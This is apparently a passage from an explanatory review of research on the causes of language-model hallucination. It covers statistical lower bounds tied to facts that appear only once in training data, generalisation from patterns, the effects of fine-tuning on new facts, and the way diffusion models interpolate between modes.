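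We can see why by removing each sentence in turn and looking for its fact in the other nine. Einstein's and Curie's birthdays still appear there, but a councillor's does not. So in three cases out of ten, the removed sentence states a fact that the others don't contain. Statisticians call the probability of meeting an unseen fact the missing mass. With n sentences, the singleton rate usually estimates it with an error on the order of 1/√n, however common or rare the individual facts are. The rate is a share of sentences, not of people. Three of the five people here appear only once, but they account for three of the ten sentences, so the rate is 30 per cent.

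If a model imitates such text faithfully, about 30 per cent of its output will state birthdays absent from its training data, because that is roughly their share of real text. But the model can't distinguish the correct ones from the incorrect ones, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so nearly all of that 30 per cent will be false.

To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and Vempala assume that each document states at most one fact and that every training document is true. They also assume that false statements greatly outnumber true ones, and that the training data give no reason to believe one unseen statement over another. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, then,

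hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration is the gap between the probabilities the model gives to statements and how often those statements appear in real text. Kalai and Vempala compare whole statements rather than tokens because people can word one fact in many ways. They also describe a learner that comes close to this lower bound. It mostly repeats facts it has seen but, with a probability equal to the singleton rate, picks an unseen statement at random. This learner is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate, so no general proof could raise the lower bound much.

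The third term is negligible for lunches, because there are countless false combinations of person, food, place and day for each true one. But for birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, so the theorem gives no lower bound unless the singleton rate is above 82 per cent. The proof also leaves out users' questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

### Generating valid answers and recognising them

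Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) removed these limits with a more general proof in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper published in *Nature*. The proof's central idea is that generating valid statements is harder than recognising them. A model's probabilities can be used to test whether a statement is valid, and if that test is often wrong, the model must also generate many errors.

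Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. Real text follows a distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The model has learned a distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ gives to E.

Now imagine a quiz in which each item is either valid or an error. Half the items come from real text and are valid. The other half are errors, each equally likely to appear. To have the model take the quiz, a researcher labels an item "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid?". The theorem is

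err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The fraction |V|/|E| is small whenever errors greatly outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold 1/|E| and the share of real text that does:

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts with p̂(x) > 1/|E|

The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only mislabelled texts are errors. Each of these has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the quiz, because errors make up half of the quiz and are equally weighted. The model generates each one with a probability of more than 1/|E|, over twice that weight, so they add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

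Below the threshold, the only mislabelled texts are valid ones that the model rates too low. Suppose these make up 30 per cent of real text. They are then 15 per cent of the quiz, and doubling that gives 30 per cent again. If δ is 0, 30 per cent of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. Hardly any of this output can be valid, because at most |V| valid texts are below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors. If δ is above 0, the share of output below the threshold may be smaller by up to δ, so the proof subtracts δ too. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

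The article extends this to prompts by counting the valid and wrong responses to each question. A question about a birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. The table applies the theorem to four imaginary models asked for one person's birthday, assuming that real text would always give the right date.

| What the model does | Error rate | δ | Floor from the theorem |
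|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 99.7% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | None |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 100% | 1 | None |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0% | 1 | None |

For the first model, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is almost exactly the true error rate. The last two models are so badly calibrated that the theorem gives no lower bound for either, although one is always wrong and the other never is.

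### Why training pushes δ towards zero

Developers don't ask for a small δ, but the usual training penalty, −log p for each token, tends to produce one. Kalai and colleagues show this with a simple adjustment. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, and rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The average penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, becomes

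loss(s) = loss(1) − p(T) × log s + log(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T))

The second term is the reduction in loss on real texts above the threshold, and the third is the loss that the rescaling adds. At s = 1 the slope of this curve is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If 50 per cent of real text lies above the threshold but only 40 per cent of the model's output does, the slope is −0.1, and raising s slightly would lower the loss. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, so a network flexible enough to make this adjustment should finish training with a δ close to 0.

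OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers closely matched how often they were right. Afterwards they matched less well. But the test used multiple-choice questions, so it did not measure calibration over freely written statements.

A small δ is also easy to achieve, because it concerns only a single threshold. Even an uninformed model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a δ of 0. This makes the theorem stronger, because a model doesn't have to be good, or even well calibrated in the usual sense, for the floor to apply.

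### A floor for arbitrary facts

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues can say how often the quiz must go wrong. They assume that each question has one right answer, which chance has picked from a list of equally likely candidates, independently of all other questions. Real text answers each question correctly some of the time and abstains the rest of the time. Let N be the number of training examples and sr the singleton rate, which here leaves out examples that abstain. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, any learning method produces a model with

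err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for chance in which facts end up in the training data. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives it from 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. With γ at 1 per cent, the constant part is 6 ln 300, or about 34.2, which the proof rounds up to 35.

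The proof relies on the fact that a model can't have learned anything from an answer it never saw. The right answers to unseen questions can therefore be treated as if they were chosen at random after training. Whatever the model's probabilities are by then, it will on average get half of the quiz wrong for those questions. Doubling that half, as the first theorem requires, gives the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

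This amount depends heavily on N. The next table assumes a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 364 wrong dates per question and a δ of 0.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | No floor |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

N is the number of examples of one type of fact, such as birthdays, not the number of tokens or web pages, so for many narrow subjects it may be too small for the theorem to give any floor. Where N is large, the floor is tight. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. On unseen questions, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise guesses. With 100 million examples, its error rate would be at most 20.1 per cent.

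That learner remembers every fact that appeared once and makes all its errors on facts that never appeared. The theorem is therefore about the missing facts, and singletons matter only because they indicate how many there are. Training text mentions national capitals constantly, so their singleton rate is 0 and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Models rarely get capitals wrong. The 20 per cent figure for birthdays is only an illustration.

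Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem holds however many such examples the text contains. A calibrated model abstains as often as the people who wrote that text, but they abstain when they themselves lack the answer. Suppose nine in ten people who write about a councillor's birthday state it correctly and one in ten writes that the date is unknown. A model that has never seen the date will abstain one time in ten and otherwise give a date, which will almost always be wrong.

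### Errors from a poor model

Some errors persist however often the training text repeats the facts, because the model can't represent the pattern. The standard example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should end with "her mind" and "his mind". The model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it must give "her" the same probability in both sentences. If that probability is q and "his" gets the remaining probability, the model is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in the second. If both sentences are equally common, its error rate is 50 per cent whatever q is.

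The same theory covers such cases. If even the best possible setting of a model's parameters gets a share opt of the quiz wrong, then for multiple-choice questions with C options and one right answer,

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

In the trigram example, C is 2 and opt is 1/2, which again gives a lower bound of 50 per cent. This version has no δ, so a model can't get below the bound by being badly calibrated, though it could by abstaining if that were allowed. Letter counting is a more recent example. The rule is simple but hard to apply for a model that reads tokens instead of letters.

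Trigram models were not well known for hallucinating, although their token probabilities are naturally well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala explain that these models mostly produced gibberish, which readers don't mistake for fact. A model must be good enough to form plausible statements before it can produce convincing falsehoods.

### Experiments with facts that appear once

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how unevenly the records repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the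 share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

That slope is only half as steep as a perfectly calibrated model would show. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because miscalibration lowers the floor, and it rose along with the singleton rate. But the singleton rate alone was a poor predictor of how often these models would hallucinate. A bigram model is also a poor model in the sense just described. It can start a record with one film and finish it with another, because it predicts each item from only the one before it. Models that used more of the preceding items hallucinated less.

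Miao and Kearns then deliberately made the models overconfident about some facts by repeating a small part of the training data. In some cases, repeating 312 examples, about 6 per cent of the data, halved a bigram model's hallucination rate while the singleton rate stayed the same. They attribute this to probability shifting towards facts the model has learned well, which leaves less for uncertain ones.

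They repeated the test with invented biographies on four small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. At a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times near the end of T5-Small's training, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent. The model's accuracy when prompted for particular facts stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

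In the two GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. These results matter because GPT-2, like most chat models, reads text only from left to right, whereas T5 reads its input in both directions. The theory allows for either outcome, because greater miscalibration lowers the minimum rate of hallucination but not necessarily the actual rate. Kalai and colleagues write that these experiments largely support their account. The experiments do support the link between singletons and hallucination, but the evidence that deliberate miscalibration helps is much weaker for models like those in use now. Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the paper tested, reviewed it for publication.

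### Accuracy and frequency in larger models

Researchers can't control the training data of large commercial models, but they can test whether those models do worse on rarer facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. They scored each of the 8,913 references they received on a scale from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. They roughly estimated how much each topic features in training text by counting the academic works about it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model whose size they knew, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. For 37 of the 38 models, references tended to be better on topics with more works, though for a few the link was very weak.

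Almost all the models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain these errors. The weakest models seemed to fill in a template. Qwen3 8B gave 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and "Smith" appeared in every topic. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

References are a difficult case for the singleton theory. Kalai and Vempala point out that a published paper usually appears in many places, including its author's web page, library indexes and other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, so there is no statistical reason why a model must invent them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to poor models, because a neural network stores titles less reliably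 than a database built from the same text.

The results from Smith and colleagues give this explanation some independent support, which it needs because any error that rare facts can't explain can be blamed on a poor model. Among 16 models of known size, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, size explained 42 per cent of the variation in scores, and the amount of literature on the topic explained a further 18 per cent. In their fitted formula, a tenfold increase in model size raises the score about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the literature on a topic. If models from one family learn from broadly the same text, about the same number of facts should be missing from each model's training text, so larger models must do better because they can store and retrieve more of it.

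The references that models got right also fit this explanation. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Small models seem to need a paper to appear in the training data far more than once or twice before they can name it reliably.

Smith and colleagues suggest that facts stored in a network interfere with one another. In their account, the network has fewer dimensions than there are facts to store, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one also brings up traces of others. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger network reduces the interference. The model recalls the fact if its signal is stronger than the interference, and otherwise produces something that only looks right. They cite an earlier estimate of about two bits of knowledge per parameter, which means a model with 8 billion parameters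 could hold about two gigabytes. The scores are consistent with this mechanism, but Smith and colleagues did not look inside the networks to test it. They also didn't vary the training data, and they note that larger models tend to have better data. One of them co-founded the service that checked the references, but the other four did the human check of its verdicts and found no case in which it had accepted an invented reference.

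Other studies find the same link between frequency and accuracy. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) used models with public training data, so the frequencies were actual counts. Pythia-12B answered questions more accurately about people and things that appeared more often in its training text. The name used in the question also affected accuracy, but less than how often the person or thing appeared overall.

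*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 100 generated references and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Accuracy levelled off at roughly 1,100 citations, beyond which the model reproduced references almost word for word. The correlation excludes references that scored zero, so it shows how accurately the model recalled papers it partly remembered, not how often it made one up entirely.

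All of this evidence concerns facts that are rare but present in the training data, while the singleton theorem concerns facts that are missing from it. Rare and missing facts lead to similar-looking errors, and both kinds of error become more common as a subject gets more obscure, so a correlation between rarity and error can't show whether a particular falsehood arose because the fact was rare or because it was missing. A larger model could correct errors about rare facts, but it would still need the missing facts to correct the others.

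### Ways around the theorem

A model can avoid the singleton floor by being miscalibrated towards abstaining. A model that has memorised every fact in its training data and answers "I don't know" to everything else will state no falsehoods, provided the data contain no errors. Its δ will be about equal to the singleton rate, because it abstains on exactly the questions that real text would have answered with facts it never saw. In the earlier example, a δ of 20 per cent would cancel the floor of 18 per cent. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

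A model that answered "I don't know" when it lacked a person's birthday would be worse at predicting text. Whenever a document stated that birthday, the model would incur a high loss because it had given "I don't know" a high probability. Pretraining therefore discourages such caution. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models.

Decoding can also break calibration, but usually without reducing hallucination. Greedy decoding turns the first model in the birthday table into the third, unless the fixed date happens to be right. The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate then no longer applies, but the answer is still a guess.

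Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined whether models can in general avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Using Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, they studied how much of a model's output consists of statements that were not in its training data, whether or not the model is calibrated. If at most one in a thousand of those unseen statements is true, their bound implies that, with 95 per cent probability, at least 98 per cent of the model's new statements are false. This is because a model can either spread its probability over many new statements, most of which are false, or concentrate it on a few, with no way to pick the true ones. Within this framework, a model can avoid falsehoods completely only by never going beyond its training statements.

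That conclusion depends on the assumption that the model can't distinguish true new statements from false ones. The assumption holds for the birthdays of strangers, but not for sums, grammar or anything else that follows a rule. Many facts fall in between. Kalai and Vempala note that a person who eats the same lunch every day is predictable, so a model could learn the habit and be right about a lunch that no document mentions. They also acknowledge that real documents, which state many facts at once, might allow fewer hallucinations than the simplified documents in their analysis.

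## How does generalising from examples lead a model to invent facts?

The singleton theorem concerns facts that follow no pattern. But real text is full of patterns, and models extend them to new cases whether or not they hold there. When a fact is missing from the training data, a model can therefore give one confident answer instead of spreading probability evenly over many possible ones.

### Paris, French and Java

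Suppose a model learns from one text that Raul lives in Paris, and from others that people in Paris speak French. If a user asks what language Raul speaks, the model may answer French, although no document says so. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws on facts it learned in training, not facts in the prompt. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ability also leads models to make false statements.

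The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which means they trained the existing models further on a smaller set of examples. The examples described people with invented names, each of whom had a fact (such as a city) and an implication (such as a language). Each association had five possible facts, and each fact always went with the same implication. The training examples gave the fact for everyone but the implication for only 20 per cent. The researchers then tested whether the models would supply the implication for the other 80 per cent.

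One of the five associations was true and paired cities with the languages people speak there. The other four were made up and paired cities with the wrong languages (Paris might go with Japanese), countries with programming languages, professions with colours, and sports with kinds of music.

The researchers ranked ten candidate answers, the five facts and the five implications, by the probability the model gave them. The mean rank is the average position of the answer that fits the pattern, counting from 0. Random ordering would give a mean rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a colour would average 2, because it would put the five colours first, in random order.

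| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

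In the last four columns, a low number means the model extended a pattern without good reason. Seventeen of these 20 numbers are below 2, and ten are below 1. A mean rank of 0.19 means the model put the made-up implication first for at least 81 per cent of the new people. The effect varied widely, though, and Qwen did no better than chance on the wrong languages, where its earlier training favoured the true ones.

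All five models did best on the true association, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its agreement with what the models had learned in pretraining. To answer that Raul speaks French, a model could use a link between Paris and French that it already had, but it had to learn the made-up links from as few as four people each. The results show that a handful of examples can be enough for a model to learn an accidental link and apply it to people it hasn't seen before. Because the comparison is uneven, they don't show that models can tell a causal link from an accidental one.

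### Why training fills the gap with the pattern

A small table with one missing cell shows how this can happen. A 1 means the model strongly associates the person with the answer.

| | Lives in Paris | Codes in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The training data determine three of the cells but not x. Models with x = 0 and x = 1 fit the data equally well, so the value a model learns depends on how it stores the table and how training adjusts it.

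Suppose the model stores every cell as a separate number. It is trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss. For a simplified transformer with one layer, Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separate cells tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared cells. Here that sum is 3 + x², which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul and Java.

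Real transformers store this information in factorised form, as two sets of numbers that they multiply together. In the simplest case, each person and each answer has one hidden number, and each cell is the product of its person's number and its answer's number. If all four hidden numbers are 1, the three known cells are correct, and the missing one has to be 1 × 1 = 1. To make it 0, the model would need a second hidden number for each person and each answer. The number of hidden numbers needed per person and per answer is called the rank of the table, so the table has rank 1 with Java filled in and rank 2 without it.

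Gradient descent on the factorised form tends towards small hidden numbers instead of small cells. The relevant quantity is half the sum of the squares of all the hidden numbers. Its smallest possible value for a given table is called the nuclear norm. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of the table above is

√(4 + (1 − x)²)

This is about 2.24 when x = 0 and exactly 2 when x = 1, so training favours filling in Java. Ana's examples have already tied one hidden number to both Paris and Java. When the model learns that Raul lives in Paris, the smallest change is to give Raul the same hidden number, which also links him to Java.

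Huang and colleagues compared the two forms on 80 people and 20 pairs of facts and implications, with training data that included the implication for one person in four. Both forms fitted the training data perfectly. The factorised form also predicted the missing implications perfectly, while the other did not generalise to them at all. Both forms can represent the same tables, so the difference must come from training.

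They also prove how strongly the factorised model favours the missing implication. After rescaling so that every answer in the training data leads the alternatives by at least 1, the missing implication leads by at least √(shown / hidden) or 1, whichever is smaller. Here "shown" and "hidden" are the numbers of people whose implication was in the training data or missing from it. With one person shown for every four hidden, as in the experiment on large models, the lead is at least 0.5. It is above 0 even if only one person in each group has both pieces of information. The formula does not depend on whether the fact causes the implication.

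The proof covers one layer with fixed attention (the part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens to use) and training that continues indefinitely. It offers a plausible explanation for the behaviour of large models, but nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in them. On its own, it also can't explain why the five models differed so much from one association to another.

### Is generalisation the same thing as hallucination?

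In *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, Wong (2025) applies the idea of missing cells to language as a whole. A tensor is a table that can have more than two dimensions. For sentences of three tokens, it is a cube with one cell for every possible combination. If the training text contains "mouse eats", the model learns which words tend to follow and which don't. It gets no such information about word pairs that never occur together, but it must still return a next-token distribution for each. Wong calls the filled-in cube a completion, and a confident entry that was not in the training text an artifact.

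If a model learns "mouse eats cheese" and "mice eat cheese", the simplest completion also puts "cheese" after the ungrammatical "mouse eat" and "mice eats", which would probably please a user who had typed those words. If the training sentences are instead "Jack Jill siblings" and "Jane John siblings", the same completion adds "Jack John siblings", which is false if Jack and John are father and son. The two sets of sentences have the same mathematical structure, so Wong argues that the model can't tell the useful addition from the false one, and concludes that "generalization is hallucination".

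In experiments with tiny transformers and random three-token sentences, Wong counted an unseen sentence as an artifact if the model gave its last token a probability of at least 0.95. The models produced 5 to 20 times as many artifacts as there were training sentences. In a separate test with 29 sentences, models with fewer parameters produced more artifacts, as the preference for low rank would suggest, but even the largest produced more than 290 of a possible 1,907. Because the sentences were random, the models had no real pattern to extend, so their confidence was unfounded.

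Wong admits that the slogan equating hallucination with generalisation is true but empty if both words just mean predictions outside the training set. The slogan is wrong if generalisation means extending a pattern correctly and hallucination means stating something false. The useful claim behind it is that one process produces both, and that claim has consequences researchers can test.

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, found some evidence that models that memorise more extend patterns less. They trained very small transformers on single-digit sums, leaving out every sum that combined 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, answered the missing sums correctly in all 40 attempts, while three larger ones failed every time. When the task was to memorise 50 capital cities, the smallest model recalled only 8 per cent and the others recalled all of them. This evidence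 is thin because it rests on four missing sums, and the smallest model got no additions right once the numbers went above 9. The models that Huang and colleagues tested had billions of parameters and still extended patterns readily.

It would also follow that reducing hallucination reduces useful generalisation. Wong suggests adding some unsupported combinations to the training data, with a special token that marks them as unsupported, but warns that this might suppress good predictions too. However, a model can learn to separate false extensions from useful ones if other training data distinguishes them. If the text also contained "Jack John friends", for example, the model could learn not to call Jack and John siblings without losing its predictions about mice and cheese.

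### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning often introduces facts that a model didn't learn in pretraining. John Schulman and others conjectured that this teaches models to hallucinate, because it rewards them for answers that their earlier training doesn't support. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

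To find out which facts were new to a model, researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they generated one answer with greedy decoding and 16 at a temperature of 0.5. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

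The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when its accuracy on separate questions peaked, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, it had learned all the unknown examples, and its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen. When all the training examples were unknown, accuracy on questions that the original model had answered reliably fell from 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point to 55.8 per cent at the end of training.

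A simple formula fitted the results well, explaining 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set, and accuracy is in per cent. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should score 44.2 per cent, and one that has learned a set of only unknown facts should score 28.6 per cent. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on questions about seven kinds of relation that were not in the fine-tuning data, but there the coefficient of U was only −3.0.

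Most of these errors concern facts the model could previously recall, so it was not simply filling gaps in its knowledge with patterns. Tracking how a model learns facts from the start helps show how these errors relate to gap-filling. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a date of birth, a birthplace and a university, and none could be inferred from the others.

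The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each value was, which includes learning that a birthplace is a city and which cities are common. Their performance then stayed flat for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the models developed the connections that link a name to the place where they store facts about that person. They began to learn who was born where only after the plateau.

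Before the third phase, the models gave each value roughly its overall frequency for every person, which is the best a model can do without knowledge of individuals. Once they began to learn about individuals, they also became overconfident about people who had never appeared in training, and their predictions for those people were worse than an even spread of probability. For example, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 5.90 for a stranger's birthday. If it puts half its probability on a single date and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss rises to about 6.57.

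The network probably invents facts about a new name because it processes the name the same way as familiar ones. It turns the name into a list of numbers and uses them to look up stored facts. A new name has no stored facts of its own, but it partly matches other names, so the lookup still returns something. The models were less confident about unfamiliar people than about people they had learned about, so they had some information about which people were unfamiliar.

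This experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Its biographies covered a fixed group of people, so once the models had seen everyone in it, training no longer penalised overconfidence about unfamiliar people. Ordinary pretraining text constantly introduces new names. Each time a model confidently predicts the wrong birthplace for a new person, the loss is high, which pushes the model back towards spreading probability evenly across possible birthplaces.

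Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people, although they had learned little about the new ones. Their attention patterns stayed stable, and a simple network with no attention showed the same loss. This suggests that new facts were corrupting old ones in the layers that store facts.

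Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this explanation against two others: that fine-tuning makes a model answer whether or not it has a basis, and that new facts use up its storage. They taught a model to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The number of new facts was the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all of them.

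Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by 39 percentage points with a million name-like places, but by at most 4 with a million random labels. Neither a general habit of answering nor a shortage of storage predicts this difference. In another test, with 10,000 new facts, Kaplan and colleagues mixed random pieces into the names to vary how closely the model's internal representations of them resembled those of real cities. As the similarity score rose from 0.45 to 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

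Their explanation treats the model as a memory that stores each answer under a list of numbers representing its subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena. It also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two lists. If enough new facts have the same effect, "Greece" overtakes "Italy" as the answer for Milan, and the model has in effect generalised from one city-like name to another.

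This account gets the order of the results right but not their size. In its formula, the disturbance grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap. With the measured similarities, a million random labels should therefore do far more damage than 10,000 name-like ones, but they did less. The similarity that Kaplan and colleagues measured therefore can't be exactly the overlap that determines the disturbance. Their experiment also covers only facts the model already had, so it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning makes models more likely to answer questions about things they never learned.

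They prevented most of the damage by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier version of itself. This reduced the fall in accuracy on ordinary facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly as many new facts. So a model can learn a new fact without spreading it to its neighbours. That doesn't refute Wong's warning about lost generalisation, though, because these facts were arbitrary and spreading them would rarely have been useful.

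A newly learned answer can spread beyond similar names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which such answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

### When the input contains little information

A model can at least infer from an unfamiliar name that the question is about a person. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, studied what happens when the input contains less information than that, or none.

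Suresh and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a model's internal numbers into a short list of active "concepts". Researchers can often tell what a concept stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The team fed 1.3 million images of pure random noise to CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and trained the autoencoders only on CLIP's responses to that noise. When they then showed the system ordinary photographs, many of the concepts were meaningful, in that the 16 photographs that activated each one most strongly had closely related labels. Artificially adding some concepts made the model give the added concept's label to all 32 unrelated images in a test batch.

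Another experiment used shuffled natural inputs and autoencoders trained in the normal way. The smaller the shuffled pieces, the more concepts were active. In a language model with 160 million parameters, shuffling text word by word activated up to 81 extra concepts on average, with the largest effect in a middle layer. Cutting images into small squares and shuffling them had a similar effect.

Suresh and colleagues interpret this as a model imposing familiar structure on input that lacks it. This is reasonable for the noise experiment, but the shuffled text is harder to interpret. Shuffling puts unrelated subjects side by side, so more concepts may be active because more topics appear to be present. An autoencoder trained on normal text may also need more concepts to describe unusual internal states.

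Their last experiment links the concepts to actual errors. Gemma 2B-IT, a small assistant model, summarised 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 to 1 for unsupported content. The concepts active in a middle layer while Gemma read an article, before it began the summary, predicted about 27 per cent of the variation in these scores. Switching off the ten concepts most closely tied to hallucination reduced the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. Part of that drop may be unrelated to the concepts, because summaries picked for their extremely high scores tend to score lower after almost any change to the model.

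The summaries also show that a model can add unsupported details even when the article is in the prompt, so missing knowledge isn't the only cause. How a model represents its input can affect whether it adds them.

### Images that fall between the examples

It is often hard to say exactly which outputs a language model's training data support. This is easier with image generators, because researchers can train them on pictures drawn by a simple program whose rules are known. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a model on such pictures of triangles, squares and pentagons, each containing at most one shape of each kind. About 5 per cent of the pictures the model generated broke this rule, for example by showing two squares. The model can't have copied these errors, because no training picture contained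 them.

The model was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, which is the direction in which the picture would become more probable. The training data form clusters, called modes, and the score should move each unfinished picture towards one of them.

The trouble arises halfway between two modes. Take data in one dimension with two equally common, narrow peaks at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. In general, for peaks at −m and m with standard deviation σ, the true score at a point x is

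score(x) = −x/σ² + (m/σ²) × tanh(mx/σ²)

Here that gives a push of about −95 at x = −0.05 and 95 at x = 0.05. The push reverses direction over a very short distance, so very few points should end up in the middle. But a neural network tends to learn a smoother curve that passes gradually through 0, so points near the middle get too weak a push, and some are still there when the process ends. Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation. They found such points between neighbouring peaks in simple data like these, and a similar kind of error in generated hands with extra fingers.

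Later work changed the smoothness directly. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) used three narrow peaks at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. A stronger penalty on large parameters or a smaller training set made the learned score smoother and produced more points between the peaks. Making the score sharper produced fewer. This is better evidence of a cause than the original observation, because the researchers varied the suspected cause and the number of errors changed with it. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also aims to correct the score between peaks.

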